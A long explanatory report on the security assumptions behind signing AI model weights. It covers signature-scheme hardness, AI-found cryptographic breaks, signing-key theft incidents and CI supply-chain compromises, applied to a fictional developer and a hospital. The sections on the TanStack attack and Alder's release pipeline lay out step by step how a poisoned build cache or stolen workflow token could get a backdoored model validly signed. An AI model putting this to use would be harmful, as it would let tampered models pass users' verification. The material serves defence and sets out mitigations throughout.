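Sigstore's timestamps cover the bytes of the signature. Normally that is enough, because an ordinary signature fits only one message, so proof that the signature existed at 10:04 also proves that the signer had signed that message by then. The fixed signature did exist at 10:04, so the timestamp is true, but it doesn't show when anyone wrote the manifest. Chainguard stresses that neither the odd key nor the timestamp design was broken on its own.

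Sigstore's transparency log, Rekor, should limit the damage somewhat. A verifier that also checks the time in the log entry would reject the new entry because it is a year too late, so the attack works only against a verifier that relies on the separate timestamp alone. Even then, if the verifier requires a log entry for each signed file, the attacker has to add one in Alder's name, which a monitor could find.

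Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released coordinated fixes for their Go, Rust and Python code the same day. They published the advisory, GHSA-2j42-fv92-333f, on 3 December. Chainguard found the flaw with an AI-driven scanner that runs open-source programs in isolated virtual machines, repeats each suspected attack to confirm it, and passes the attacks it confirms to human engineers.

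Fixing Fulcio would stop new certificates of this kind, but a verifier running old code would still accept one issued earlier, so the hospital also has to update its own checking program. Alder signs with a different algorithm, but that gives no protection unless the hospital's program rejects Ed25519 altogether, because the attacker picks the key type. Anyone can search the public log of Fulcio's certificates for the identity point to see whether somebody has used the trick.

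### Factoring, curves and quantum computers

Even with perfect software and random keys, the security of a signature scheme depends on a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Nobody has proved that such problems are hard, so confidence in them comes from decades of failed attempts to solve them quickly.

In RSA, the oldest signature scheme still in wide use, Alder publishes a number n, the product of two secret primes p and q, and an exponent e. The secret exponent d satisfies ed = 1 up to multiples of (p − 1)(q − 1). The signature on a hash h is the remainder of hᵈ after division by n, and the verifier checks that sᵉ leaves the remainder h. With p = 3, q = 11 and e = 3, the secret exponent is 7. A hash of 4 gives the signature 16, and 16³ = 4,096 leaves 4 after division by 33. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 × 11 can compute the 7 and sign as Alder. In RSA-2048, n has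 617 decimal digits. (Real schemes also pad the hash before signing.)

Elliptic-curve schemes, which include Ed25519 and the older ECDSA, rest on the difficulty of finding a from A = aB.

Quantum computers, which calculate with quantum states instead of ordinary bits, threaten both. In 1994 Peter Shor showed how a large enough quantum computer could factor n or recover a in feasible time. Nobody has built such a machine, but estimates of how large it must be keep falling. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports that a paper published on 23 November 2026 used AI-assisted optimisation to reduce the resources needed for the theoretical quantum attack on RSA-2048.

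The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has standardised replacements that should also withstand quantum computers, including ML-DSA for general use. Its public key contains a table of numbers G and a list t = Gs + e, where s and e are secret lists of small numbers. Without e, anyone could recover s from G and t using school algebra. Adding e prevents this, and the best known alternatives amount to searching for short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. ML-DSA builds its table from repeating blocks, which keeps keys and signatures short and makes the lattice a "structured" one.

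SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. To sign a single bit, a signer could pick two random secrets, publish their hashes, and later reveal one secret for 0 or the other for 1. A forger would have to find an input that hashes to a published value. SLH-DSA uses a more efficient version of this idea, with trees of hashes that let one short public key authenticate a very large number of such keys.

| Scheme | Rests on | Signature size | Large quantum computer |
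|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | elliptic curves | 64 bytes | breaks it |
| RSA-2048 | factoring | 256 bytes | breaks it |
| ML-DSA | structured lattices | 2,420 to 4,627 bytes | no practical attack known |
| SLH-DSA | hash functions | 7,856 to 49,856 bytes | no practical attack known |

Websites care about signature size because they send signatures with every connection. Alder signs once per release, and the largest SLH-DSA signature would add less than one part in two million to its 140 GB of weights. This makes the conservative option unusually easy to use for model signing.

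The US National Security Agency (NSA) already separates the two uses in CNSA 2.0, its list of approved algorithms for national security systems. Stern (2026), in conference slides from March, lists ML-DSA-87, the strongest version of ML-DSA, for general signatures and LMS or XMSS for signing software and firmware. LMS and XMSS are hash-based, like SLH-DSA, but the signer must keep track of which one-time keys it has used, because reusing one can let others forge signatures. SLH-DSA doesn't require this tracking, but its signatures are longer.

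### HAWK

In 2026 AI systems began to find weaknesses in signature schemes themselves. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based scheme that had reached the third round of a NIST competition for further post-quantum signatures. The company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would help an attacker, but nobody had found a usable one.

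For HAWK-256, the smallest size, the expected work to recover a signing key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, a factor of about 67 million, which puts the attack within reach of ordinary computers. The Hacker News (2026) also gives Anthropic's estimates for the larger sizes, which fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ operations for HAWK-512 and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² for HAWK-1024. Both remain impractical to attack. HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its old level of security, which would remove much of its appeal.

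The evidence is good because anyone can run the code Anthropic released against a fresh key. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in lattices. HAWK had by then survived two years of expert review. *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES*, an online commentary, reports that HAWK's designers then withdrew it, but The Hacker News had found no decision by NIST or the designers when it reviewed the record.

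No production system used HAWK, so nobody's signed models were at risk. Late breaks are also normal in these competitions. Another NIST candidate, SIKE, was broken on a laptop in an hour. But the attack shows that two years without a published weakness is less evidence of security than it used to be.

### The lattice result of 30 November

Anthropic's next result was a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices, the family of problems behind ML-DSA. Anthropic published it on 30 November in a set of four papers written with unreleased Claude models. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 researchers, released its assessment the same day. Anthropic had given several members the results two weeks earlier.

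According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the running time is roughly

n^(c · log n),

where n is the size of each repeating block and c depends on k, the number of blocks along a side. Older attacks take time exponential in n, so for large enough n the new one must win. How large is the whole question. ML-DSA uses n = 256, whose base-2 logarithm is 8, so the formula gives 256^(8c) = 2^(64c).

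Suppose, for illustration, that c = 16 and that an older attack takes 2^(n/2) steps. At n = 256 the older attack is faster, taking 2¹²⁸ steps to the new one's 2¹⁰²⁴. At n = 65,536 the new attack is faster, taking 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps to the older one's 2³²⁷⁶⁸. Both attacks are infeasible at either size.

The group estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few for the attack to break the smallest version of ML-DSA, under assumptions that favour the attacker. The new algorithm gains its advantage as n grows, but ML-DSA reaches its higher security levels by adding blocks and keeps n at 256. The group still thinks it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack soon, and leaves open whether they will ever make it work against the real standards.

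Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by conventional computers. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), the company still ranks ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms but calls the finding "a limited signal" that structured lattices may have further weaknesses. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) advises ML-DSA users to do nothing for now, because changing keys in a hurry is more likely to cause harm.

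Unlike the HAWK result, this one cannot be tested by running it, so the evidence is the mathematics and the judgment of experts who have read it. Caution is sensible after only a few weeks. In August, Simon, a researcher at Amazon Web Services, had claimed a still stronger quantum algorithm that would also work on lattices without the repeating structure (*A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem*). That claim is hard to reconcile with the review group's view in November that unstructured lattices look safer than before.

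Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* points out that the attack does not affect SLH-DSA, because SLH-DSA does not use lattices. The review group recommends combining schemes that use different mathematics. Alder could sign each manifest with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. A forger would then have to break both schemes, provided the hospital's program requires both signatures to be valid. If the program accepts either one, the forger needs to break only the weaker scheme.

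### The official warnings and the RSA rumours

The lattice papers came out during a scare, which The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) traces to the preceding weekend, when an Anthropic security engineer linked to the review group's new website on X. People speculated about a large breakthrough, and some spread rumours that AI laboratories were cracking RSA-2048.

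On 2 December, the NSA said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use", and it told operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms. A joint statement the same day from the NSA, CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) and the White House's cyber office said the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

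Many readers found the two hard to reconcile. In ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, Steve Povolny of the security firm Exabeam argues that both can be true, because current encryption holds but adversaries can record encrypted traffic now and read it once they have a better method. His argument doesn't apply to signatures, because a recorded signature contains nothing to decrypt later. This difference also explains why the US government set an earlier deadline for encryption keys than for signatures. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* gives the end of 2030 for exchanging encryption keys on the most important federal systems and the end of 2031 for signatures.

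Nobody has publicly shown that AI, or anything else, can factor RSA-2048. Researchers said that the lattice result does not threaten RSA, and the method in the 23 November paper requires a quantum computer that does not exist. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported on 3 December that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

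The rumours had some basis, though. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed on something that was "a big deal" and that he could not yet give all the details, according to Scripps News' *AI advances could threaten the encryption protecting your data*. The NSA was also urging people towards lattice-based standards, which would be odd advice if the undisclosed discoveries were mainly about lattices, so the discoveries may well concern older algorithms. It is unknown whether they amount to a faster attack, a flaw in common software or something else, so the confident versions of the rumour go beyond the evidence.

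### What a break would do to signed models

Model signing depends on the older algorithms. Sigstore restricts signers to fixed combinations of signature algorithm and hash function, so that nobody can pair a strong algorithm with a broken one. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes three combinations: ECDSA on the curve P-256 with SHA-256, ECDSA on P-384 with SHA-384, and Ed25519 with SHA-512. All three use elliptic curves, and none is on the CNSA 2.0 list.

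If Alder signs with a certificate, it can use any algorithm its certificate authority supports, which today usually means RSA or elliptic curves. Ryan notes that some systems have begun to sign software and certificates with ML-DSA. But changing only Alder's own key would not be enough. A forger who can break the authority's RSA key can issue himself a certificate in Alder's name, so every signature in the chain has to be strong.

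Suppose that in 2032 someone can compute an elliptic-curve signing key from its public key. The hospital's copy of Alder's 2026 model would be unaffected if the hospital had verified it in 2026 and kept it somewhere safe. The original `model.sig` would still verify, but the forger could make an equally valid one for a backdoored model. Anyone who downloaded "Alder's 2026 release" in 2032 therefore couldn't tell from a successful check whether it came from Alder.

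The login route's disposable keys would not prevent forgery, because the public key stays in the certificate inside `model.sig` and a forger could derive the private key from it. A trusted timestamp could still distinguish old signatures from new forgeries, provided the timestamp's own signature could not also be forged (see Assumption 5).

Alder could protect its old releases by signing them again before the break. This would take little work, because Alder signs only the manifest, which is a few hundred bytes, and the SHA-256 hashes in it don't depend on factoring or curves. Alder would need to still exist and have a trustworthy copy of its old manifests. Models whose developers have shut down or lost interest would keep their old signatures, but users of those models could record the hashes themselves before the break.

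### Who can check

The hospital cannot detect a perfectly forged signature, because the forgery satisfies the same equation as a genuine one.

Before running a model, an organization can check the conditions that the signature's mathematics depends on. Its verification program can refuse keys like the identity point and reject algorithms that its staff no longer trust. Staff can keep the program up to date and occasionally test that it still rejects a deliberately altered model, as Red Hat did by deleting a configuration file. Such a test would have caught a program that always reports success, but not the Ed25519 flaw, which appeared only when somebody submitted a key that no ordinary test contains.

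People who read and attack the software can find its faults later, and Sigstore's open code lets outsiders do this. Alder can also compare the public log with its own list of releases. A signature in Alder's name that Alder never made would be evidence of a forgery or a stolen login, though Alder could not tell at first which it was.

The hospital relies on cryptographers to publish any weaknesses they find in the mathematics behind signatures. That happened with HAWK, when Anthropic told the designers about its finding in June and published it with code in July. But someone who found a fast way to factor RSA-2048 and wanted to use it would have good reason to keep it secret, and their forged signatures would still pass the hospital's checks.

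## Assumption 3: only the developer can make the key sign

An attacker who cannot forge Alder's signature can still try to obtain a genuine one. He might copy the signing key and use it on his own computer, or get Alder's systems to sign a file for him. In both cases `model.sig` verifies, and the hospital's check shows nothing unusual.

The hospital needs Alder to have exclusive control of the signing key, meaning that the key is used to sign only what Alder has decided to sign. Key secrecy, meaning that nobody outside Alder has a copy of the key, isn't enough, because an intruder could use the key to sign their own model without taking it out of Alder's building.

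### A key that never left its hardware

A hardware security module is a device that creates a signing key, stores it and makes signatures internally. Other programs send the module something to sign and get a signature back, but they cannot read the key. Someone who breaks into a server connected to the module therefore cannot steal the key.

Adobe kept its code-signing keys in such modules, in physically secure buildings, according to iTnews' *Hackers raid Adobe, compromise certificate to sign malware*. But in 2012 the company found two malicious programs with valid Adobe signatures. Intruders had got into one Adobe machine and from there into a build server, a computer that assembles finished software. The server could send requests to Adobe's signing service, so the intruders used it to submit their own programs by the same procedure as genuine Adobe software. *Adobe certification revocation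 for October 4th* (Esler, 2012) quotes Adobe's confirmation that nobody had extracted the key.

Adobe had restricted the build server's account so that it could read the source code of only one product and had no rights over the signing keys beyond requesting signatures. The account could still get another party's program signed, because the signing service did not check whether submitted programs were Adobe's.

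The hardware still reduced the damage. An intruder who depends on the module can sign only while he can reach it, and Adobe cut off that access by shutting down the signing system. With a copied key, he could have kept signing on his own computer.

A module at Alder would have the same weakness. The signing program sends it a short hash, which looks equally random whether it came from a tested model or a backdoored one, so the protection depends on who may send requests and what they have to do first.

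### How signing keys leak

OpenAI had to replace signing certificates twice in the spring of 2026. Both incidents concerned its apps, not model weights, but the automated jobs involved resemble those a developer might use to release a model.

On 31 March attackers published poisoned versions of Axios, a library that many JavaScript programs use. They had hijacked a maintainer's account, and Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group, as The Hacker News reported. One of OpenAI's automated jobs downloaded a poisoned version and ran it. The same job signed OpenAI's Mac apps, including ChatGPT Desktop and Codex, and had access to the certificate for doing so. (In this context "certificate" usually includes the matching signing key, which is the part worth stealing.)

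OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) gives two causes. The job referred to an outside component by a movable label instead of a fixed version, and it had no minimum waiting period before accepting newly published packages.

OpenAI concluded that the malware probably did not take the certificate, based on when the malware ran, when the job loaded the certificate and the order of the job's steps. It still treated the certificate as compromised, which was right because copying a key does not change it, and a thief could have used the key to make a fake ChatGPT app appear genuine. OpenAI did not publish the detailed timings, so outsiders cannot check its conclusion.

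OpenAI announced the incident on 10 April and set full revocation for 8 May, 38 days after the exposure. Revoking the certificate at once would also have made macOS block new downloads and first launches of OpenAI's genuine older apps. In the meantime, the company relied on notarisation, Apple's approval of each app, because macOS by default blocks apps without it. OpenAI stopped new approvals under the old certificate, reviewed the past ones and found nothing unexpected.

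The review is good evidence that nobody had a fake app notarised, but it can't show that nobody else has the key. It would also miss a fake app that reached users without Apple's approval, if those users were willing to click past the warning.

Model signing has no equivalent of notarisation, so someone with Alder's long-lived key could immediately sign a backdoored model without anyone else's approval. Alder also could not search a third party's records for misuse, because signing with the key creates no such records by default.

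Three days after the planned revocation date, the TanStack attack described below infected two OpenAI employees' devices. The malware took some credentials from internal source-code repositories that the two employees could access. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), those repositories included signing certificates for its iOS, macOS and Windows apps, and the company's answers to users also mention Android. OpenAI found no malicious software signed with the certificates. It replaced them and gave Mac users until 12 June to update. It had begun rolling out stronger protections after the Axios incident, but the two devices did not have them yet.

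Anyone who can read a repository can copy a key stored in it. If Alder kept its model-signing key there, the key would be only as safe as the least protected laptop with access.

In 2023 a group operating from China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens and read the email of US government officials. Microsoft could not establish how the key was stolen. The key dated from 2016 and was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft's systems checked tokens let the group into business accounts too. The US Cyber Safety Review Board found that the key and the flaw together gave access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, according to Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024).

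In Microsoft's first detailed explanation, summarised in TechTarget's *How Storm 0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft*, a signing system crashed in April 2021 and saved a snapshot of its memory. The snapshot should have left out the key, but a timing fault left it in, and engineers' tools failed to detect it. The snapshot then reached a debugging environment, where the group found it after taking over an engineer's account. Microsoft updated this explanation in March 2024, and in April Help Net Security reported that the company still did not know how the group had stolen the key.

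Microsoft's key signed logins rather than files, but its investigators had far more staff and records than most model developers would have. They still could not determine how the key got out, so Alder's assurance that its own key has never leaked is only as reliable as Alder's records.

It is hard to say how often attackers sign malware with stolen keys, because a signature from a stolen key is identical to a genuine one and any count includes only discovered thefts. Related evidence suggests that attackers often don't need the signing key. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* lists causes of compromise such as phishing, stolen long-lived publishing credentials, expired domains that a stranger re-registered, and unsafe automated workflows.

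After attackers poisoned the security scanner Trivy in March 2026, the security company GitGuardian found 474 public repositories that had run the malicious code, according to The Hacker News. It also found 1,750 Python packages set up to fetch the poisoned versions automatically. These figures show how many places ran or could have run the malicious code, but not how many of them held a signing key.

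### The TanStack attack step by step

TanStack is a group of open-source libraries for building web applications. Its maintainers publish them through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and one library has more than 12 million downloads a week. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes. All 84 had valid attestations, though the attacker had not stolen a signing key or an npm password.

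TanStack builds its packages with GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs, called workflows, on temporary machines. TanStack's *Postmortem* gives the sequence, in UTC:

1. On 10 May the attacker copied TanStack's repository to his own account, renamed the copy to make it harder to find, and added malicious code.
2. At about 10:49 the next morning he proposed a change to TanStack's project. GitHub normally waits for a maintainer's approval before it runs a newcomer's code, and one of the workflows did wait. Another, which measured the size of the packages, used a trigger called `pull_request_target` that skips the approval. At 11:11 a new version of the proposal put the malicious code in front of this workflow, which ran it.
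3. The code planted malicious files among the packages that the job had downloaded. At 11:29 GitHub saved those packages in a cache, a store that later jobs reuse to save time, under the exact label that TanStack's release workflow would look for. Two minutes later the attacker emptied his proposal and closed it.
4. At about 19:15 a maintainer accepted two unrelated, harmless changes from other people. Each one started the release workflow, which loaded the poisoned cache.
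5. The release workflow had permission to request an identity token from GitHub, which npm accepts in place of a password. The malicious code read the token out of the machine's memory.
6. The code used the token to publish directly to npm, first at 19:20 and again from the second run at 19:26.

The person who wrote the size-measuring workflow had seen part of the danger and given its build job read-only permissions. But that setting does not restrict writes to the cache, and GitHub shares one cache between jobs of this kind and release jobs. The attacker's methods were already public. A researcher had described the cache technique in 2024, and the script that searched the memory came from an attack in March 2025.

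The malware broke TanStack's tests, so the workflow skipped its publishing step and both runs ended as failures. The attacker's code ran in the same job with the same permission as that step, and it published the packages anyway. TanStack states that its publishing workflow was not compromised, which is true only in the narrow sense that the publishing step never ran.

An outside researcher reported the attack at about 19:50. By then the packages were stealing credentials from the computers of people who installed them and using those credentials to poison other packages. The attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. TanStack had no alarm of its own and says it was lucky, since a more careful attacker could have kept the tests working and gone unnoticed for hours longer.

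The attestations correctly listed the repository, workflow and branch that had produced the packages. GitHub had issued the token, and Sigstore's Fulcio had accepted it as it would a token from any other release.

### Build Levels 2 and 3

Press reports soon treated the attack as a failure of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that grades how well a build system protects the software it produces. Its central idea is provenance in a narrow sense, an attestation that records which system built a file, from which source and with which settings. The current specification, SLSA's *Build*, defines these levels:

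| Level | What it requires | What it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Build Level 1 | A record of how the file was built, perhaps unsigned | Mistakes |
| Build Level 2 | A hosted build platform that generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| Build Level 3 | A platform that also keeps runs from influencing one another and keeps the key that signs the record away from the build's own steps | Tampering during the build |

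At Level 2 an outsider cannot produce a valid record for TanStack's repository from another machine. This blocks the common trick of publishing an impostor package under a similar name. But code running inside TanStack's own build may still be able to reach the signing credentials.

The security company StepSecurity said the malicious packages carried valid Build Level 3 attestations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) called the packages the first documented npm malware with valid Level 3 provenance, citing StepSecurity and two other security firms, Wiz and Snyk.

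The maintainers of SLSA dispute the level. They agree that the attestations were cryptographically valid and indistinguishable from those on genuine packages. But npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, they write, and the attack broke three rules that a Level 3 platform must enforce:

- No build may poison a cache that another build uses.
- No build may reach the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance.
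- No build may persist in the environment of a later build or influence it.

The maintainers are right about the definition, though they have a framework to defend. A level describes the platform, and the platform let one job poison another's cache. The security firms' practical warning is also right, because people who had checked the attestations would have accepted the malware. A valid signature doesn't show the level, so a user has to find out separately what the builder guarantees.

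A real Level 3 platform would have stopped this attack by isolating the cache and keeping the signing identity out of the build's reach. It would not have corrected the dangerous trigger, because SLSA does not cover whether a project's workflows are set up safely, and an attacker can use the same mistake to steal other credentials. The platform also doesn't check the source code, so if a maintainer accepts a malicious change, it will build that change and sign an accurate record of the build.

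A rule that accepted only the expected builder and workflow would not have helped users either, because the attestations correctly named both. The SLSA maintainers note that an alert on packages published from failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes. Such an alert would have worked here because the malware happened to break the tests.

Reaching Level 3 also moves some of the trust to other people. On GitHub, a project currently reaches that level by calling a shared workflow that someone else wrote, so its users depend on whoever controls that workflow. An earlier version of the SLSA specification recommended that many projects use the same build platform, so that users have fewer platforms to trust. But a fault in a shared platform affects every project that uses it.

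### Alder's release pipeline

Suppose Alder automates its releases. A release job fetches the final weights from storage, converts them to safetensors, checks that the model loads, writes the manifest and signs it. Alder also publishes its loading code and accepts improvements from outsiders. A second job tests these contributions and shares a cache of Python packages with the release job.

An attacker could follow the TanStack sequence almost exactly. He would propose a small change to the loading code, and the testing job would run it and poison the cache. When Alder next released a model, the release job would load the cache and run the attacker's code. The attacker would then have two options.

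He can steal the job's identity token, exchange it for a certificate for his own key, and sign a model he has prepared elsewhere. The certificate's short life hardly hinders him, because he can write the manifest weeks earlier and sign it in a moment. The log then contains a signing that matches none of Alder's releases.

Alternatively, his code can alter `weights-2.safetensors` just before the release job hashes it and change nothing else. Alder's own program then signs the altered model. The log contains one entry for one release, at the expected time and from the expected workflow, so counting entries would not reveal the change. To detect it, Alder needs a hash of the weights taken before the release job handled them.

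An attacker who stole signing access could not always put a model on Alder's page. At npm, one token authorised both the signature and publication, but a model hub may require a separate credential for uploads. An attacker without that credential would have to distribute the model through a mirror or a message. The hospital is still exposed if its software accepts any copy with Alder's signature, whatever its source.

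On the certificate route, the OpenAI cases show the danger of loading a signing key from a file in a release job. If Alder did this, it would expose the key to every package the job runs. A Level 3 build platform would not necessarily prevent this, because SLSA's rule protects the key that signs the provenance record, not Alder's model-signing key. Alder could still pass the model-signing key to a build step on an otherwise well-isolated platform.

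Alder can make the attack harder by signing in a separate job that uses no cache or outside code and receives only the finished files. It can also refer to every package by a fixed hash and wait some days before accepting new versions. Researchers noticed the malicious TanStack packages within about half an hour, so even a one-day wait would have kept them out. The Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy* also recommends giving each workflow only the permissions it needs and running tools that scan workflows for known mistakes. It warns that without such precautions, an attestation is only an accurate record of a compromised build.

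Comparing hashes would catch the altered weight file. Alder's evaluation team can record the hashes of the files it tested, and an employee can refuse to sign anything that differs. Because converting the files to safetensors changes the hashes, a colleague would have to repeat the conversion on a separate machine and compare the results, as the SLSA maintainers suggest for software packages. Repeating the conversion takes much less computation than repeating the training.

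Human approval is also more practical for models than for libraries. TanStack's *Postmortem* lists the lack of review for individual publications as one of the failings, but such review would be tedious for a project with dozens of packages and frequent releases. Alder may release a model only a few times a year, so an employee could approve each signature on a hardware device. Alder could even require two employees, each holding part of the key. Approval is useful only if the employees compare the model's hash with the one from testing, since they can't judge the weights by looking at them.

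### What short-lived certificates change

On the login route, someone who breaks into Alder's systems a month after a release finds no signing key to steal. This would have prevented the kind of exposure OpenAI had, where malware could reach a reusable key.

Alder still needs the disposable key to stay secret for the few minutes that its certificate lasts, but an attacker usually has no reason to chase it. He can bring his own key if he can get a token that says he is Alder. The assumption about key secrecy thus becomes an assumption about logins and build systems:

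| How Alder signs | What an attacker needs | How long he can sign |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key in a file | A copy of the file | Until verifiers stop accepting the key |
| Long-lived key in a hardware module | Control of a machine that can send the module requests | While he keeps that control |
| An engineer's login | Her password and second factor, or a session in which she has already logged in | Minutes per token, repeatable while he can get new ones |
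| An automated workflow's login | His own code running inside the workflow | Minutes per run, repeatable while the workflow remains poisoned |

The TanStack attack shows why the last column matters. Each of the two runs published a different set of malicious packages with a fresh token. The tokens were short-lived, but the attacker could have reused the poisoned cache at every release until somebody cleared it. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) summarises discussions in which some developers made a similar point, that dropping long-lived tokens removes one target but a compromised workflow can still obtain publishing rights for every package tied to its repository.

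The login also gives signing power to people who don't work on the release. An IT administrator who can reset the password of releases@alder.example can sign as Alder, and so can anyone who steals the administrator's account. If signing is automated, anyone who can edit the release workflow or slip code into it can sign too. Alder should count these people as holders of its signing key, even though no key exists between releases.

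Other parties still hold long-lived keys, including the certificate authority and the identity provider. In 2023, attackers used a stolen Microsoft key to forge logins, and Microsoft is one of the identity providers that the model-signing library accepts. Nothing suggests that the attackers tampered with anyone's signatures, but a similar theft could let someone sign in the name of a provider's customers without accessing their accounts (Assumption 4).

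For many developers the login route is probably safer, since it removes a common kind of theft and asks little of them. A developer with few releases and a security staff could reasonably prefer to keep a key in hardware and have a person approve each use. If the developer connects that hardware to an automated job that can request signatures freely, its setup has the same weakness Adobe's had.

### Who can check

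An outsider cannot observe whether a key is secret. Copying a key changes neither the key nor the signatures it makes, so the hospital's program returns the same result before and after a theft. Alder can give the hospital a promise, an auditor's report or a description of its procedures. Some hardware modules can also produce a signed statement that a key was created inside the device and cannot leave it. That is better evidence of secrecy, but it doesn't show who can use the device to sign.

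Alder itself can see more. It can keep the hardware module's list of signing requests on a separate system and investigate any request that doesn't match a release. If the key cannot leave the module, this list covers every signature made with it. No such list exists for a key stored in a file, because a thief can copy the file and sign on his own machine. Alder can also look for signs that malware ran near the key, as OpenAI did, but finding none is weak evidence that the key is safe if Alder kept few records.

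Outsiders can sometimes examine the build system instead. TanStack's workflows were public, and *TanStack Compromised* (Lupin & Holmes, 2026), a security firm's report, claims that the firm's scanner mapped the whole chain of weaknesses on 16 April, 25 days before the attack, and that the firm then warned its customers. The firm published the claim after the attack while promoting its own product, and no independent source confirms the date. The claim is plausible, though, because anyone who knew the technique could have seen the unsafe trigger and the shared cache in the public files. Outsiders have no comparable files to read when a model developer trains and releases from private systems.

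The build platform is harder to inspect, even for the developers who use it. The SLSA framework's Build Environment track aims to let users verify the platform's core components and trace where they came from. According to the track's introduction, a fully secure platform is very hard to build and run because it has so many interconnected layers.

The hospital is somewhat more likely to learn of a theft once the thief uses the key. A misused login leaves an entry in Sigstore's log, where Alder can find it (Assumption 5), and a backdoored model may eventually reach someone who recognises that Alder never released it. If the thief has copied a long-lived key but not yet used it, there is no evidence of the theft for anyone outside Alder to find.

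## Assumption 4: certificate authorities and identity providers vouch for the right party

An attacker who can neither forge Alder's signature nor use Alder's signing key can still make his own key pair and get someone to certify that it belongs to Alder. If he signs a backdoored model with that key, the hospital's check succeeds, because the signature is mathematically correct and the certificate contains Alder's name. Alder may have done nothing wrong and may not know that the certificate exists.

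Apple's *TN3161 Inside Code Signing Certificates* divides checking signed code into two steps. The computer first confirms that the code has not changed since it was signed with a particular private key, then decides whether to trust the matching public key in this context. Assumptions 1 and 2 mostly concern the first step. The second step uses certificates, so it depends on other organisations having done their work properly.

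### From the root to Alder's key

Suppose Alder buys its certificate from a commercial authority, the fictional Beech. The hospital's program then deals with three certificates.

| Certificate | Public key it contains | Key that signed it |
|---|---|---|
| Beech's root certificate | Beech's root key | Beech's root key |
| Beech's issuing certificate | Beech's issuing key | Beech's root key |
| Alder's certificate | Alder's public key | Beech's issuing key |

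The program starts at the bottom and works upwards:

1. Verify(issuing key, Alder's certificate, its signature) = accept.
2. Verify(root key, issuing certificate, its signature) = accept.
3. The root certificate is on the hospital's list of accepted roots.

The root certificate's signature on itself doesn't show who made it, since anyone can create a root certificate with the name Beech in it. The hospital accepts Beech's root only because that root is on the list. The program also checks that the issuing certificate permits its holder to certify others. Without that check, Alder could use its own ordinary certificate to issue one in a competitor's name.

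Beech uses two keys so it can keep the root key offline and use the issuing key for daily work. If somebody steals the issuing key, Beech can replace it without asking its customers' customers to install a new root.

Steps 1 and 2 establish that Beech signed a statement about Alder. They do not establish that Beech checked who was asking for it.

### Any authority can vouch for any name

A program's list of accepted roots is called its root store. Microsoft, Apple, Google and Mozilla each maintain one with many roots on it, because websites and software companies buy certificates from different authorities. The rule in step 3 requires only that the chain end at some root on the list. It doesn't tie the name Alder to Beech, so a certificate for Alder from an authority that Alder has never heard of also passes.

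Cloudflare runs a public service at the address 1.1.1.1 that looks up other internet addresses. Its genuine certificate for the service came from the certificate authority DigiCert. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), a Croatian authority called Fina also issued twelve certificates for that address between February 2024 and August 2025, without permission. Windows trusted Fina's root by default and so accepted these certificates, but Android, Apple's systems, Chrome and Mozilla's software did not.

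Cloudflare learned of the certificates in September 2025, more than 18 months after Fina issued the first. Perincic reported to Mozilla's tracker, in *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, that Fina attributed them to internal testing. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused them but could not verify Fina's assurance that it had destroyed the private keys. The lesson, according to the blog Unmitigated Risk, is that an adversary can ignore the large authorities and look for a small one with poor controls that some systems still trust.

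A short calculation shows how the risk grows with the length of the list. Suppose a root store contains 100 authorities and each has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of issuing a false certificate. If the failures are independent, the chance that none of them does so is 0.999 multiplied by itself 100 times, so

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.905 = 0.095.

The chance of at least one false certificate is about 9.5 per cent in a year and about 63 per cent over ten years.

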